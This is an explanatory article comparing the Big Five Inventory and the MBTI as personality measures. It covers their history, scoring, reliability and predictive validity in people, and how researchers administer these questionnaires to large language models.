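# The Big Five Inventory and the MBTI as personality tests for language models

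## What are the Big Five Inventory and the MBTI, and how does a language model take them?

The Big Five Inventory (BFI) and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) are questionnaires that turn a person's description of herself into a short personality profile. The BFI scores her on a continuous scale for each of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The MBTI assigns her to one of 16 distinct types, each labeled with four letters, such as INTJ or ESFP. Academic psychologists mostly work with the Big Five and have found little evidence that people fall into distinct types, but the MBTI remains one of the most widely used personality tests.

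Since about 2022, researchers have given both kinds of questionnaire to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from the text that comes before it. It has no life history or old friends against which to check its description of itself. But it will usually answer when a prompt asks whether it is outgoing, and its answers can be scored to produce a profile, as a person's can. Researchers disagree about how meaningful these profiles are.

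### Why evaluators borrow human questionnaires

Most tests of AI systems are benchmarks, which score answers as right or wrong. That works for arithmetic but not for measuring whether a chatbot tends to be warm, blunt, cautious or quarrelsome, since none of these is a correct answer. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, review work applying psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, to models. They connect a model's expressed traits with its safety, its biases, the toxicity of its output and the experience of its users. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing LLMs*, note that when models offer mental health support and tutoring, their traits may subtly influence users, especially adolescents.

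Giving a model a questionnaire takes much less work than studying these tendencies directly by reading thousands of conversations. A questionnaire needs only a few dozen short prompts, a program can score it, and psychologists have already collected answers from very large numbers of people for comparison.

Researchers can give a model such a test without assuming that it has an inner life. Psychologists call what a test is meant to measure a construct. For a model, Ye and colleagues define a construct as a systematic pattern of responses and make no claim about any underlying psychological state. This definition leaves open whether a model's responses to a questionnaire follow the same pattern as the other text it produces.

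Researchers also use language models in other roles in personality research. In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish between using a model to assess people, using a model to simulate people, and assessing the model itself, and they warn that each needs its own standards. In practice, simulation and assessment overlap, because many researchers tell a model to play a character before giving it the questionnaire.

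### Where the two frameworks came from

The Big Five grew out of lists of dictionary words that describe people. Early personality psychologists reasoned that people coin words for the differences between people that matter to them, so a complete list of these words would include all the important differences. John, Naumann and Soto (2008) trace the history of these lists in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*. In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 English terms that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. In the 1940s, Raymond Cattell reduced the 4,500 terms that named traits to 35 variables, largely because analysing a longer list would have been too expensive at the time.

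Those calculations were factor analyses, which look for a few underlying dimensions that would account for the correlations among many ratings. If people rated as talkative also tend to be rated as outgoing and energetic, one dimension can stand in for all three words. Each word has a loading, which shows how closely it follows the dimension and in which direction. In one data set that John and colleagues report, psychologists described 280 men and women they had observed over a weekend. "Talkative" loaded .85 on extraversion and "quiet" loaded −.83, while "organized" loaded .80 on conscientiousness.

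Cattell believed he had found 12 factors, but others who reanalysed his data could not confirm them. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal examined eight samples and found five recurring factors. Lewis Goldberg named them the Big Five in 1981, using "big" to mean that each was very broad. In 1990 Goldberg found the same five in self-ratings on 1,710 adjectives, which mattered because most earlier studies had used Cattell's short list. Meanwhile, Paul Costa and Robert McCrae had been building a questionnaire for neuroticism, extraversion and openness (hence its name, NEO). In 1983 they noticed that their three scales resembled three of the five factors and added agreeableness and conscientiousness.

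The Big Five dimensions summarise how people use words to describe themselves and each other. No theory of the mind predicted that there would be five. The dimensions' basis in language is relevant when a language model takes the test, because the model was trained on enormous quantities of those words.

The MBTI started from a theory. In 1917 Katharine Briggs, an American with no formal training in psychology, began sorting people into four temperaments: meditative, spontaneous, executive and social. When an English translation of Carl Jung's *Psychological Types* came out in 1923, she judged that his scheme resembled hers but went much further. Jung described two ways of perceiving (sensation and intuition) and two ways of judging (thinking and feeling), each of which a person could direct outward or inward. During the Second World War, Briggs and her daughter, Isabel Briggs Myers, turned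 Jung's scheme into a questionnaire to help women entering industry find jobs that suited them. They added a fourth pair of their own, judging and perceiving. Myers learned how to construct a test from the head personnel officer of a Philadelphia bank.

The official test still has those four pairs, which its publisher calls dichotomies. Schaubhut, Herk and Thompson (2009), in *MBTI® Form M Manual Supplement*, gloss them for the publisher as follows:

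- Extraversion or Introversion (E or I): where a person focuses attention and gets energy.
- Sensing or Intuition (S or N): how a person takes in information.
- Thinking or Feeling (T or F): how a person makes decisions.
- Judging or Perceiving (J or P): how a person deals with the outer world.

Myers considered the direction of a preference more important than its strength, and Schaubhut and colleagues write that everyone inherently belongs to one of the 16 types. The MBTI's categories were therefore set before anyone collected data, whereas the Big Five researchers used data to determine the number of dimensions.

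### The questionnaires themselves

Nobody owns the Big Five personality model, and several questionnaires measure its traits. The questionnaires differ mainly in length and in whether they also score facets, the narrower traits that make up each broad trait.

| Questionnaire | Items | How the respondent answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 (1991) | 44 | Agreement, 1 to 5 | Five traits |
| BFI-2 (2017) | 60 | Agreement, 1 to 5 | Five traits, 15 facets |
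| NEO-PI-R (1992) | 240 | Agreement, five steps | Five traits, 30 facets |
| IPIP-NEO-120 (2014) | 120 | Accuracy, five steps | Five traits, 30 facets |
| TIPI (2003) | 10 | Agreement, 1 to 7 | Five traits, two items each |
| MBTI Form M (1998) | 93 | Choice between two options | Four letters |
| OEJTS | 32 | A point between two opposed phrases | Four letters |
| 16Personalities | about 60 | Agreement, seven steps | Four letters and a fifth scale |

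The BFI-44 was designed to have clear items and to take five to ten minutes. Ten judges had sorted 300 adjectives among the five traits, and they agreed almost unanimously on 112. The test's items are short phrases built from typical adjectives, because people rate a bare adjective less consistently. For example, "original" became "Is original, comes up with new ideas".

The 2017 revision, the BFI-2, balanced the items in each scale. Agreeing with a reverse-keyed item lowers the trait score, as with "Tends to be quiet" for extraversion. Some respondents agree with almost anything, a habit called acquiescence, and reverse-keyed items cancel out its effect if a scale has enough of them. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, by Soto and John, points out that the old openness scale had eight items keyed towards the trait and only two against it. In the BFI-2, six of each trait's 12 items are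 reverse-keyed. Soto and John also renamed neuroticism "negative emotionality" and openness "open-mindedness", because many readers took "neurotic" as a diagnosis and "open" to mean sociable. Work on language models usually keeps the older names. The official page, Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, permits research use and offers forms of 30 and 15 items, but recommends the full version for most studies.

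The NEO-PI-R is a commercial product. The IPIP-NEO questionnaires cover the same traits and facets with items from a public collection, the International Personality Item Pool. The Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI) takes about a minute and is for studies with no time for a longer test.

Form M, the standard version of the MBTI, is also commercial, and its items are under copyright. Many people and language models said to have taken the MBTI have actually taken a free imitation. One is the Open Extended Jungian Type Scales (OEJTS), an open-source test in which the respondent marks a point between two opposed phrases. Another is 16Personalities, a popular website that reports the four MBTI letters plus a fifth scale, assertive or turbulent. Its makers describe its scales as reworked Big Five traits, so a study that reports a model's "MBTI type" from that site has used something close to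 a Big Five test with each score reduced to one of two categories.

### One respondent, scored both ways

Marta, an invented respondent, answers four conscientiousness items, three from the BFI-44 and one from the BFI-2. She uses the scale in the copy of the BFI-2 hosted by UC San Diego, which runs from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"), with 3 as neutral.

| Item | Marta's answer | Score |
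|---|---|---|
| Does a thorough job | 4 | 4 |
| Is a reliable worker | 5 | 5 |
| Perseveres until the task is finished | 3 | 3 |
| Sometimes behaves irresponsibly (reverse-keyed) | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |

The scores sum to 16, and dividing by 4 gives Marta a conscientiousness score of 4.0. An evaluator who forgot to flip the last item would get 3.5. Someone who answered 4 to all four items would also score 3.5, but with balanced keying, where two items are keyed each way, the same answers would give 3.0, the neutral midpoint.

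On an MBTI-style test, Marta chooses between two options for each item. John and colleagues match the judging–perceiving pair with conscientiousness, so three invented items on that pair can cover similar ground. Marta would rather plan a weekend in advance than see how it goes (J), works on tasks as they come up rather than from a list (P), and prefers to finish well before a deadline rather than in a last push (J). She is scored as a J because she chose J twice and P once, and three more sets of items would supply her other letters.

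If Marta had answered one of her J items differently, her letter would have changed to P. Changing her answer to one agreement item by one point would have moved her trait score only from 4.0 to 3.75 or 4.25. The real Form M has far more items, so a single answer rarely changes a letter, but a small change in answers still can if the person is near the middle. Form M also computes a continuous score underlying each letter, and Schaubhut and colleagues use these scores, not the letters, to correlate two sittings of the test.

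### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between scores from two sittings of the same test, perhaps a month apart. Internal consistency concerns a single sitting: do people who score high on one item of a scale also score high on the others? The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

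Here k is the number of items, and variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose four people answer a three-item scale.

| Person | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 |

The item variances sum to 5.5, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 5.5/14.5), or about .93. The total varies much more than the items do because the items rise and fall together. If the items were unrelated, the variance of the total would equal the sum of their variances, and alpha would be zero. Ye and colleagues count values above .8 as high.

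A high alpha does not always mean a better scale. Soto and John note that a scale becomes more internally consistent but predicts less when its items are all nearly the same. Five rewordings of "I am polite" would have a high alpha but miss most of agreeableness. Alpha also depends on differences between respondents. If every respondent gives identical answers, all the variances are zero and alpha is undefined, which rarely happens with people but happens easily with a language model.

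Validity is the extent to which evidence, of several kinds, supports reading a score as a measure of the trait it is named for. Content validity means that the items cover the whole construct, so a test of agreeableness needs items on trust and compassion as well as manners. Structural validity means that the items group as the theory predicts, so a factor analysis of the BFI should return five clusters with the right items in each. Convergent validity means that a score correlates with other measures of the same thing, and divergent validity means that it does not correlate with measures of something else. Predictive validity means that a score forecasts something outside the questionnaire, such as a person's job performance or a model's conduct in conversation.

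Comparisons between groups also require measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to the underlying trait in the same way in both groups. Without it, equal scores can mean different things. Ye and colleagues compare using human inventories on models to a familiar mistake in cross-cultural psychology, where researchers take a test from one culture to another and assume that the concept applies there too.

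### How a model takes the test

The evaluator first turns each item into a prompt. A typical prompt contains an instruction to rate how well a statement describes the respondent, the meaning of the numbers 1 to 5, the statement, and a request to reply with only a number. According to Ye and colleagues, evaluators commonly keep the original wording of the items and change only the format.

Evaluators also choose whether to give the model all 44 items in one conversation or each item in a separate one. In a single conversation, earlier answers can influence later ones, as they can when a person fills in a form and sees what she has already written. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so a run of 5s makes another 5 more likely. *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, a study from 2025, raises this concern about inventories that put items on the same trait in sequence.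 Evaluators who want independent answers start a new conversation for every item, which has no counterpart in human testing.

The evaluator then has to get a number out of the model. The simple way is to let it write a reply and have a program find the digit. Some replies contain none, for instance because the model writes that it is an AI and has no personality, and the evaluator must decide whether to ask again, reword the prompt or drop the item. Another method skips the written reply and reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible next tokens. Suppose that these are .05 for "1", .05 for "2", .10 for "3", .50 for "4" and .30 for "5". The expected answer is

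1 × .05 + 2 × .05 + 3 × .10 + 4 × .50 + 5 × .30 = 3.95.

The probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers show how strongly it favours one, which a single answer of "4" does not. Some companies do not give access to these probabilities.

Whether it helps to repeat an item depends on the settings. Under greedy decoding, the model always outputs the most probable token, so the model in the example would answer 4 every time. If the software samples from the probabilities, the answers vary and average about 3.95 over many runs. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Evaluators who sample usually ask each item many times and take the mean. Ye and colleagues recommend looking at both modes, since greedy decoding is easy to reproduce but can leave out much of what the model might have answered.

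Scoring is then the same as it was for Marta. For the Big Five Inventory, the evaluator reverses the scores on reverse-keyed items and averages the items for each trait. For the MBTI, the evaluator counts the choices and assigns letters. Careful evaluators also repeat the test with reworded items or reordered options, because these changes can alter a model's answers considerably.

### Who counts as a respondent

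Alpha, factor analysis and most other psychometric tools need many respondents who differ from one another. Researchers who test models have produced such samples in three ways, and the same statistic means something different in each.

One approach is to run the same model many times. The differences between runs then come from random sampling, so any correlation between items across runs is a correlation in noise. Repeated runs can show how stable a model's answers are under fixed conditions, but they are a poor basis for claims about traits, which are supposed to be lasting differences between individuals.

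Researchers can get more varied answers by using personas. They put a short character description, such as an age, an occupation and a few habits, before each item and repeat the test with hundreds of descriptions. Ye and colleagues call this treating the model as a population. It produces enough variation for a factor analysis, but that variation comes from the researchers' descriptions. A high alpha across personas is evidence that the model portrays a described character consistently from item to item, but it doesn't show whether the model has a consistent profile without a persona.

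The closest parallel to a human sample is a set of different models, each counted as one respondent. Cadei and Internò (2025), in *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, pooled Big Five scores for 31 models released between 2020 and 2025. That is a small sample for personality research, and many models share developers, methods and training text, so they are less independent than 31 strangers. The scores also came from several studies that used different questionnaires. Cadei and Internò converted the scores to a common scale from 0 to 1, but this cannot correct for differences in how the original researchers worded their prompts.

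### Which frameworks researchers use

The Big Five is the main framework for testing the personality of language models. Cadei and Internò write that psychometric tests of models rely primarily on it. *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* names the IPIP-NEO-120 and the BFI as the predominant instruments, and *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) gives the BFI as a leading example beside the Short Dark Triad, a test of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. *FATE-5* (2026), on controlling Big Five traits in models, lists the BFI, BFI-2, NEO-FFI (a 60-item short form of the NEO), IPIP-NEO-120 and TIPI as the established choices. These descriptions don't show how much more often the Big Five is used than other frameworks.

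Some researchers still use the MBTI, particularly computer scientists who build agents with assigned personalities. Ye and colleagues dismiss it as lacking robust validity. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) acknowledges the criticism but chooses the MBTI anyway, arguing that four binary dimensions are easier to use and evaluate than five continuous ones. *Structured Personality Control and Adaptation for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the MBTI translates well into behaviour and is already widely used. Dong and colleagues add that its items need only a seventh-grade reading level, which most models can manage. These arguments from convenience may be good enough for someone who wants 16 recognisable characters for a simulation, but they give no reason to think that the MBTI's four letters measure anything.

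## How do the two compare as measures of people?

Research on people supports the MBTI more than its reputation among academic psychologists suggests. The continuous scores behind its four letters are about as consistent as Big Five scores, and they correlate with four of the five traits. The MBTI is weaker mainly because its publisher reduces each score to one of two letters and because none of its scales covers neuroticism.

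### Reliability of the underlying scores

The MBTI's continuous scores appear reliable, although critics often call the test unreliable. Capraro and Capraro (2002) pooled 70 reliability coefficients from earlier studies and got a mean of .815. Thinking–feeling had the lowest mean, .764, which is still above the conventional minimum of .70. The Myers & Briggs Foundation's *Reliability and Validity of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator Instrument* cites the same meta-analysis in the test's defence, but also reports that coefficients for thinking–feeling ranged from .64 to .87.

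More recent evidence is consistent with this, but only a small share of the published studies provide it. *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* (Erford, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gathered 193 studies that used Form M between 1999 and 2024, with a total of 57,170 participants. Only ten articles reported internal consistency, which ranged from .845 to .921, while 178 reported how common each type was in a sample. Outside the publisher's manual, the review found no studies of the test's structure and no retest studies. The Myers & Briggs Foundation responds in its summary of the review that the analysis missed several retest studies from the early 2000s.

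The publisher's own documents are therefore the main source on how stable the scores are over time, and they disagree with each other.

| Test and source | Cronbach's alpha | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MBTI Form M, 1998 manual | .91–.92 | .94–.97 (four weeks) |
| MBTI Form M, 2009 supplement | .80–.92 | .67–.73 (under a week to over four years) |
| MBTI Global Step I, 2018 manual | .87–.89 | .81–.86 (up to 15 weeks) |
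| NEO questionnaires, 1992 manual | .86–.92 | .75–.83 (three months) |

Schaubhut and colleagues concluded in the 2009 supplement that Form M was at least as reliable as the NEO and several other tests. They based this comparison on the manual's four-week figures, although they had just reported much lower ones from 409 people who took the test twice. The correlations were only .65 to .81 even among the 70 people who retook it within three weeks, so the long gaps between some of the sittings don't explain the difference. That group is small, and people who take a commercial test twice may be unusual, but Schaubhut and colleagues don't explain the difference either.

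The MBTI's best retest evidence comes from Global Step I, the version that replaced Form M in 2018. The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes the test, reports correlations of .81 to .86 for 1,721 people who retook it within 15 weeks. These are slightly higher than the NEO's three-month correlations. The Form M data are less favourable, but even there the correlations for the MBTI's continuous scores are not much lower than the NEO's.

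### What happens to the letters on a retest

A retest correlation describes how well people keep their positions relative to one another. With a few assumptions, it can also be used to work out how many people keep the same MBTI letter.

Let X be a person's score on one scale at the first sitting and Y her score at the second, both measured from the median. A positive score earns one letter and a negative score the other. If the scores are normally distributed, with the same spread at each sitting and a retest correlation of r, then

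Y = rX + √(1 − r²) × E,

where E is random variation unrelated to X. Now plot everyone on a graph with X on one axis and E on the other. They form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction from the centre. Two lines run through the centre: on one, X changes sign, and on the other, Y does. The angle between them is arccos(r). Anyone in the two wedges between the lines has changed letter, and the wedges cover a share arccos(r)/π of the cloud. The chance of keeping the letter is therefore

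1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The chance of getting the same letter twice rises from one half when the correlation is zero to 1 when it is perfect. For extraversion–introversion, the correlation in the 2009 supplement is .73. Arcsin(.73) is about .818, and dividing that by π gives .26. The chance is therefore .50 + .26 = .76, so about one person in four would change that letter.

| MBTI scale | r, supplement | Keep the letter | r, manual | Keep the letter |
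|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion–Introversion | .73 | 76% | .95 | 90% |
| Sensing–Intuition | .70 | 75% | .97 | 92% |
| Thinking–Feeling | .72 | 76% | .94 | 89% |
| Judging–Perceiving | .67 | 73% | .95 | 90% |
| All four letters | | 31% | | 66% |

The bottom row is the product of the four chances. On the supplement's figures, fewer than a third of people would get the same four-letter type twice. Even on the manual's figures, which would be outstanding for any personality test, a third of people would get a different type a month later.

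The calculation assumes normal scores, a cut at the median, and four scales on which people change letter independently. None of these assumptions holds exactly. The MBTI cuts each scale at its midpoint, which may not be the median, and an uneven split makes letters somewhat more stable. Schaubhut and colleagues describe a sample of 8,836 people in which the splits ranged from almost even on sensing–intuition to 61% thinking and 39% feeling, so the resulting error should be small. Ross and Stricker (1962), in *The Intercorrelations and Reliability of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator Scales*, found that the first three scales were independent of one another in high school and college samples. Where two scales correlate, people near the middle of one tend to be near the middle of the other, so slightly more people keep all four letters than the multiplication implies.

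Observed rates fit the formula reasonably well. The best-known figure is that 50% of people change at least one letter within five weeks. The psychologist David Pittenger popularised it in 1993. In a 2018 white paper, the Myers-Briggs Company traced the figure to a 1979 study of an older form and objected that critics were still quoting it decades later. For Form M over four weeks, the company reports that 65% of people kept all four letters and 93% kept at least three. The formula gives 66% and 95% using the manual's correlations.

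Pittenger's 50% figure is still about right for the current test, though the objection that it rests on outdated data is fair. The company says that just over half of people get the same four letters when they retake Global Step I. The formula gives 43% for that version, so the letters are somewhat more stable than the simple model predicts.

The company replies that just over half is eight times what chance would produce, since a random draw from 16 types would match only 6.25% of the time. This shows only that the test isn't worthless, since a test that kept just 31% of people in the same type would still beat chance by a factor of five. The company also notes that about 90% of people keep three or four letters, and that the letter that changes is usually the one on which the person had scored nearest the middle. This last point also follows from the model. With r at .73, someone exactly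 at the median has an even chance of changing letter, someone one standard deviation away has about a 14% chance, and someone two standard deviations away has less than a 2% chance. The letter is therefore reliable for people with a pronounced preference, but on a bell curve most people are within one standard deviation of the middle.

The company makes a better point in the MBTI's favour when it says that no one reports how often people keep the same combination of Big Five categories. If someone split each of the five NEO traits at the median, the three-month correlations above imply that only about 31% of people would get the same five labels twice, the same share as for the four letters in the MBTI supplement. Without neuroticism, the figure would be about 39%. The instability comes from splitting scores into categories, which the Big Five mostly avoids because its users report the scores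 themselves.

### Do people come in types?

Splitting each MBTI scale into two letters would be justified if people fell into two groups on it. The score would then be an imperfect measure of a person's true category, and the letter would be the result to report. The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes the MBTI, takes this position in the white paper and compares a preference to handedness. Most people use both hands, it argues, yet nearly everyone is right-handed or left-handed, and it would be odd to call the majority ambidextrous. On this view, a Big Five test measures how much extraversion a person shows, while the MBTI identifies whether extraversion or introversion comes naturally to them.

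If most people clearly belonged to one side of each MBTI dichotomy, their scores should form two humps with a dip between them. Researchers have repeatedly looked for this pattern and found a single hump. McCrae and Costa (1989), in *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model*, gave the MBTI to 267 men and 201 women aged 19 to 93 and compared the results with self-reports and peer ratings on their own NEO inventory. They found no support for true dichotomies or distinct types. They concluded that the MBTI measured four relatively independent dimensions, and that either Jung's theory was wrong or the test captured it badly. They were hardly neutral, having created a rival questionnaire, but researchers more sympathetic to types have not found two humps either.

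One of these was the psychologist Lou Hicks, who made what may be the best case for types in *Conceptual and Empirical Analysis of Some Assumptions of an Explicitly Typological Theory* (1984). Hicks argued that the evidence to look for is a sudden jump, at the midpoint of the scale, in something outside the test, rather than two humps in the scores. Suppose that scores on a scale of hard-driving "Type A" behaviour formed a single hump, but people just on the Type A side of the midpoint had heart attacks as often as extreme Type As, and far more often than people just on the other side. Most psychologists would then accept that the two sides differed in kind.

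Hicks looked for such a jump in 104 employees of a rural school system in the American South, half of them sensing types and half intuitive. Myers had written that sensing types trust direct experience more than the written word, so Hicks asked the employees how many books they read in a year and checked whether they borrowed from the public library. The sensing–intuition scores did not have two separate peaks, but both measures of reading changed sharply at the midpoint of the scale. One of them also changed sharply at the midpoint of extraversion–introversion. Hicks found only weak evidence for type theory's further prediction that the letters combine to give each type characteristics that the separate letters don't explain.

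This result deserves more attention than it usually gets, but it is weak evidence for a theory of 16 types. The sample was small, and Hicks deliberately chose an outcome on which a break seemed likely. Earlier reports of similar breaks, such as one in teachers' ratings of how gregarious students were, covered only some of the four scales, and Myers's theory requires a break on all of them.

The publisher cites other evidence for types, but most of it fits a trait model equally well. In the white paper, the company argues that the pairs are not artificial because they correlate with scales on other tests, including Big Five tests. They would correlate whether or not the underlying differences came in categories. The company also cites factor analyses. Schaubhut and colleagues found that the items of Form M fell into the four expected groups, and a 2003 analysis of an earlier form had a similar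 result. These are good evidence that the MBTI has four dimensions, but factor analyses of this kind can't show whether people cluster at the ends of them.

The company also describes a study in which 160 students rated imaginary managers of each type on a list of workplace behaviours. Researchers compared these expectations with colleagues' ratings of 4,450 real managers whose type was known. The more letters an imaginary and a real manager had in common, the better the ratings matched. Because the real managers were rated by colleagues rather than by themselves, this suggests that the MBTI picks up differences other people can see. But four separate traits whose effects add up should also produce a match that improves with each shared letter.

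After receiving an MBTI result, the respondent reads about the preferences and chooses a "best-fit" type, which may differ from the scored one. Big Five tests usually lack this step. In the sample of 8,836, who did this online, 72.9% accepted all four letters. Those who rejected their extraversion–introversion letter had an average clarity score of 6.5 out of a possible 30 on that scale, against 15.0 for those who kept it. Schaubhut and colleagues treat the agreement between scored and chosen types as evidence of validity. It is weak evidence, because participants had just studied the theory and seen their result, and more than a quarter still changed at least one letter.

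The company also cites a study in which 1,886 people rated several type descriptions. On average, people of each of the 16 types rated their own type's description highest, even against the description of a type that differed by one letter. This is a good answer to the criticism that MBTI descriptions, like horoscopes, would suit anyone. It is weaker evidence that the test is accurate, because a person who has just answered that she likes parties will recognise herself in a description of someone who likes parties.

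### How the four scales map onto the Big Five

McCrae and Costa found that the four MBTI scales measure aspects of four of the Big Five traits, though their study is best known for its criticism of types. Later work has confirmed this finding. The Myers-Briggs Company reports a 2016 meta-analysis by Arneson, covering seven samples and 2,243 people who took an older form of the MBTI and a version of the NEO. Schaubhut and colleagues report a smaller comparison of 185 people who took the MBTI's Form M and picked adjectives from a list to describe themselves.

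| MBTI preference | Matching Big Five trait | Correlation, 2016 meta-analysis | Correlation, adjective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Extraversion | .79 | .70 |
| Intuition | Openness | .65 | .44 |
| Feeling | Agreeableness | .42 | .47 |
| Judging | Conscientiousness | .53 | .54 |

Arneson corrected the correlations for measurement error, which raises them, but even then only the extraversion scales come close to being interchangeable. A correlation of .79 means that two scales share about 62% of their variance, while .42 means about 18%, so treating "feeling" as another word for "agreeable" would often be a mistake. Some MBTI scales also correlate with a second Big Five trait. In the meta-analysis, thinking types scored somewhat higher on conscientiousness (.26), and perceiving types scored higher on openness (.25). Of the four MBTI scales, judging–perceiving seems to mix traits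 the most, and McCrae and Costa questioned the publisher's interpretation of it.

The two also match less closely on individual facets. *Correlations between the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator and the Neo Personality Inventory Facets* (MacDonald, Anderson and colleagues, 1995) tested 209 psychology undergraduates and found only low to moderate correlations between the MBTI scales and the facets of neuroticism, extraversion and openness. A person's MBTI type can therefore be used to guess her broad Big Five profile, but not to reliably predict her facet scores.

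Neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety, low mood and emotional instability, has no MBTI counterpart. In the meta-analysis its strongest link was with introversion, at just .27. The company says neuroticism was not part of Jung's or Myers's theory, so nobody wrote items for it. It suspects that the link with introversion arises because tests of adjustment confuse the two and Western culture is biased against introverts. Leaving neuroticism out also suits the publisher's position that all 16 types are equally valuable, which is much easier to say of planners and improvisers than of people who are often anxious and people who seldom are.

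The company argues that critics who think the MBTI has no validity ought to say the same about the Big Five, since the two correlate so strongly. This argument answers the claim that the MBTI measures nothing. It doesn't support the four-letter types, though, because the correlations come from the continuous scores. It also doesn't rule out that a Big Five test could do the same job and measure neuroticism too.

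### Predicting people's lives

Ferretti, Greenberg and Nnaemeka, who work on the website Clearer Thinking, compared how well the two frameworks predict facts about people's lives. They gave 559 paid participants in the United States a Big Five test and an MBTI-style test, then asked about 37 outcomes, such as how often they exercised, how many close friends they had and how satisfied they were with life. The official MBTI is proprietary, so the team wrote its own questions based on the same theory. Each test had 60 items, answered on a seven-point agreement scale.

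For every outcome, the team fitted a statistical model to nine-tenths of the participants and used it to predict the answers of the remaining tenth, repeating this until everyone had been left out once. They tested on left-out participants because adding a fifth predictor to a model with four never worsens its fit to the data it was built on, even if the fifth is useless. They measured accuracy with R, which is similar to a correlation and equals 1 when prediction is perfect.

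| Information used for prediction | Average R over 37 outcomes |
|---|---|
| All Big Five traits | .23 |
| Big Five without neuroticism | .18 |
| MBTI-style continuous scores | .15 |
| MBTI-style letters | .11 |
| Astrological sun signs | 0 |

The Big Five outperforms the letters by .12, and the intermediate rows break down that difference. Leaving out neuroticism accounts for .05, and reducing the MBTI-style scores to letters accounts for .04. The remaining .03 is the difference between four continuous Big Five traits and four continuous MBTI-style scales, which Ferretti and colleagues accept could be a fluke. Adding the MBTI-style results to the Big Five did not improve its predictions at all.

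The loss from using letters is close to what one would expect statistically. When a normally distributed score is split at its median, its correlation with any linearly related outcome is multiplied by √(2/π), or about .80. That would reduce an R of .15 to .12, and the observed figure was .11. The rule should apply well here because the team assigned letters at the sample median and found that all four scales were approximately normally distributed.

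The Big Five's lead is real but small in absolute terms. Its average R² was .06, so the five traits together accounted for about 6% of the differences between people on a typical outcome. People also reported the outcomes themselves, in the same sitting as the personality questions. Someone in a low mood that day may describe herself as more anxious and less satisfied with her life, which would make neuroticism look like a better predictor than it is.

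In Scientific American's *Personality Tests Aren't All the Same. Some Work Better Than Others*, the team told general readers that the MBTI-style test was halfway between science and astrology. The Myers-Briggs Company sent a letter of protest, which the team published with its own reply. The company mainly objected that the study did not use the MBTI and so revealed nothing about it. The team answered that it had never claimed to test the official version, and offered to do so if the company provided it for free.

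How far the result applies to the official MBTI depends on how closely the substitute test resembles it. Among 118 participants who said they knew their MBTI type, the team's test matched a modest 72% of individual letters and 32% of whole types. Some participants had probably misremembered their type or taken it from an unofficial website, though, and the retest calculation above shows that even the official test would often give the same person a different result the second time. The value of .11 may well not hold for Form M, but the official test also cuts continuous scores into categories and leaves out neuroticism, so it shares those weaknesses.

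The company also objected to the statement that the Big Five was "about twice as accurate", because correlations can't be compared as simple ratios. This is correct, but the usual alternative, comparing the variance explained, favors the Big Five even more. Variance explained is the square of the correlation, so .23 against .11 becomes a ratio of more than four to one.

The company's deeper objection is that the MBTI is meant to describe people and help them develop, and that nobody should use it to hire staff or forecast performance. It reports that 88% of 927 people surveyed by its European distributor said they made more use of their strengths after learning their type. A test can be useful in this way without predicting much. But the company agreed in its letter that a valid test should correlate with outcomes, and it cited studies in which MBTI types did, including research on the occupations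 people choose. It also lists studies in which the MBTI improved on predictions from a Big Five test, for example of trust. These studies are reasons to doubt that the Big Five contains everything in the MBTI. But because the company uses predictions to defend the MBTI, it can't dismiss an unfavourable comparison of how well the two tests predict outcomes as irrelevant.

The MBTI-style report did better on one measure. In a follow-up with 236 people, 19% disagreed that their Big Five report made them feel good about their personality, compared with 10% for the MBTI-style report. Participants also rated the MBTI-style report as slightly more accurate, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. The company responded that the team had written both reports itself, and that the official ones do discuss a type's weak points. Still, "thinking" is a kinder label than "low agreeableness",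 and leaving out neuroticism means there are fewer unflattering results to report.

### What is still disputed about the Big Five

The Big Five has the better record, but psychologists have not settled how personality is organised, or even whether five is the right number of factors. In factor analysis, the number depends on which words or items are included and on when the analyst decides that another factor explains too little to keep. A rival model called HEXACO, for instance, has six factors, adding one for honesty and humility.

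The five traits also overlap. In the Clearer Thinking data, extraverts tended to be less neurotic (a correlation of −.28) and more open and conscientious. Some of this may come from people who describe themselves favourably on everything, and some may reflect broader traits that each span several of the five. Either way, the five scores provide less than five independent pieces of information. Big Five questionnaires can also be more reliable in some groups than in others. The Myers & Briggs Foundation cites a 2016 review by Gnambs that found both good and poor reliability for the same Big Five instrument in different samples, and argues that the MBTI deserves the same allowance.

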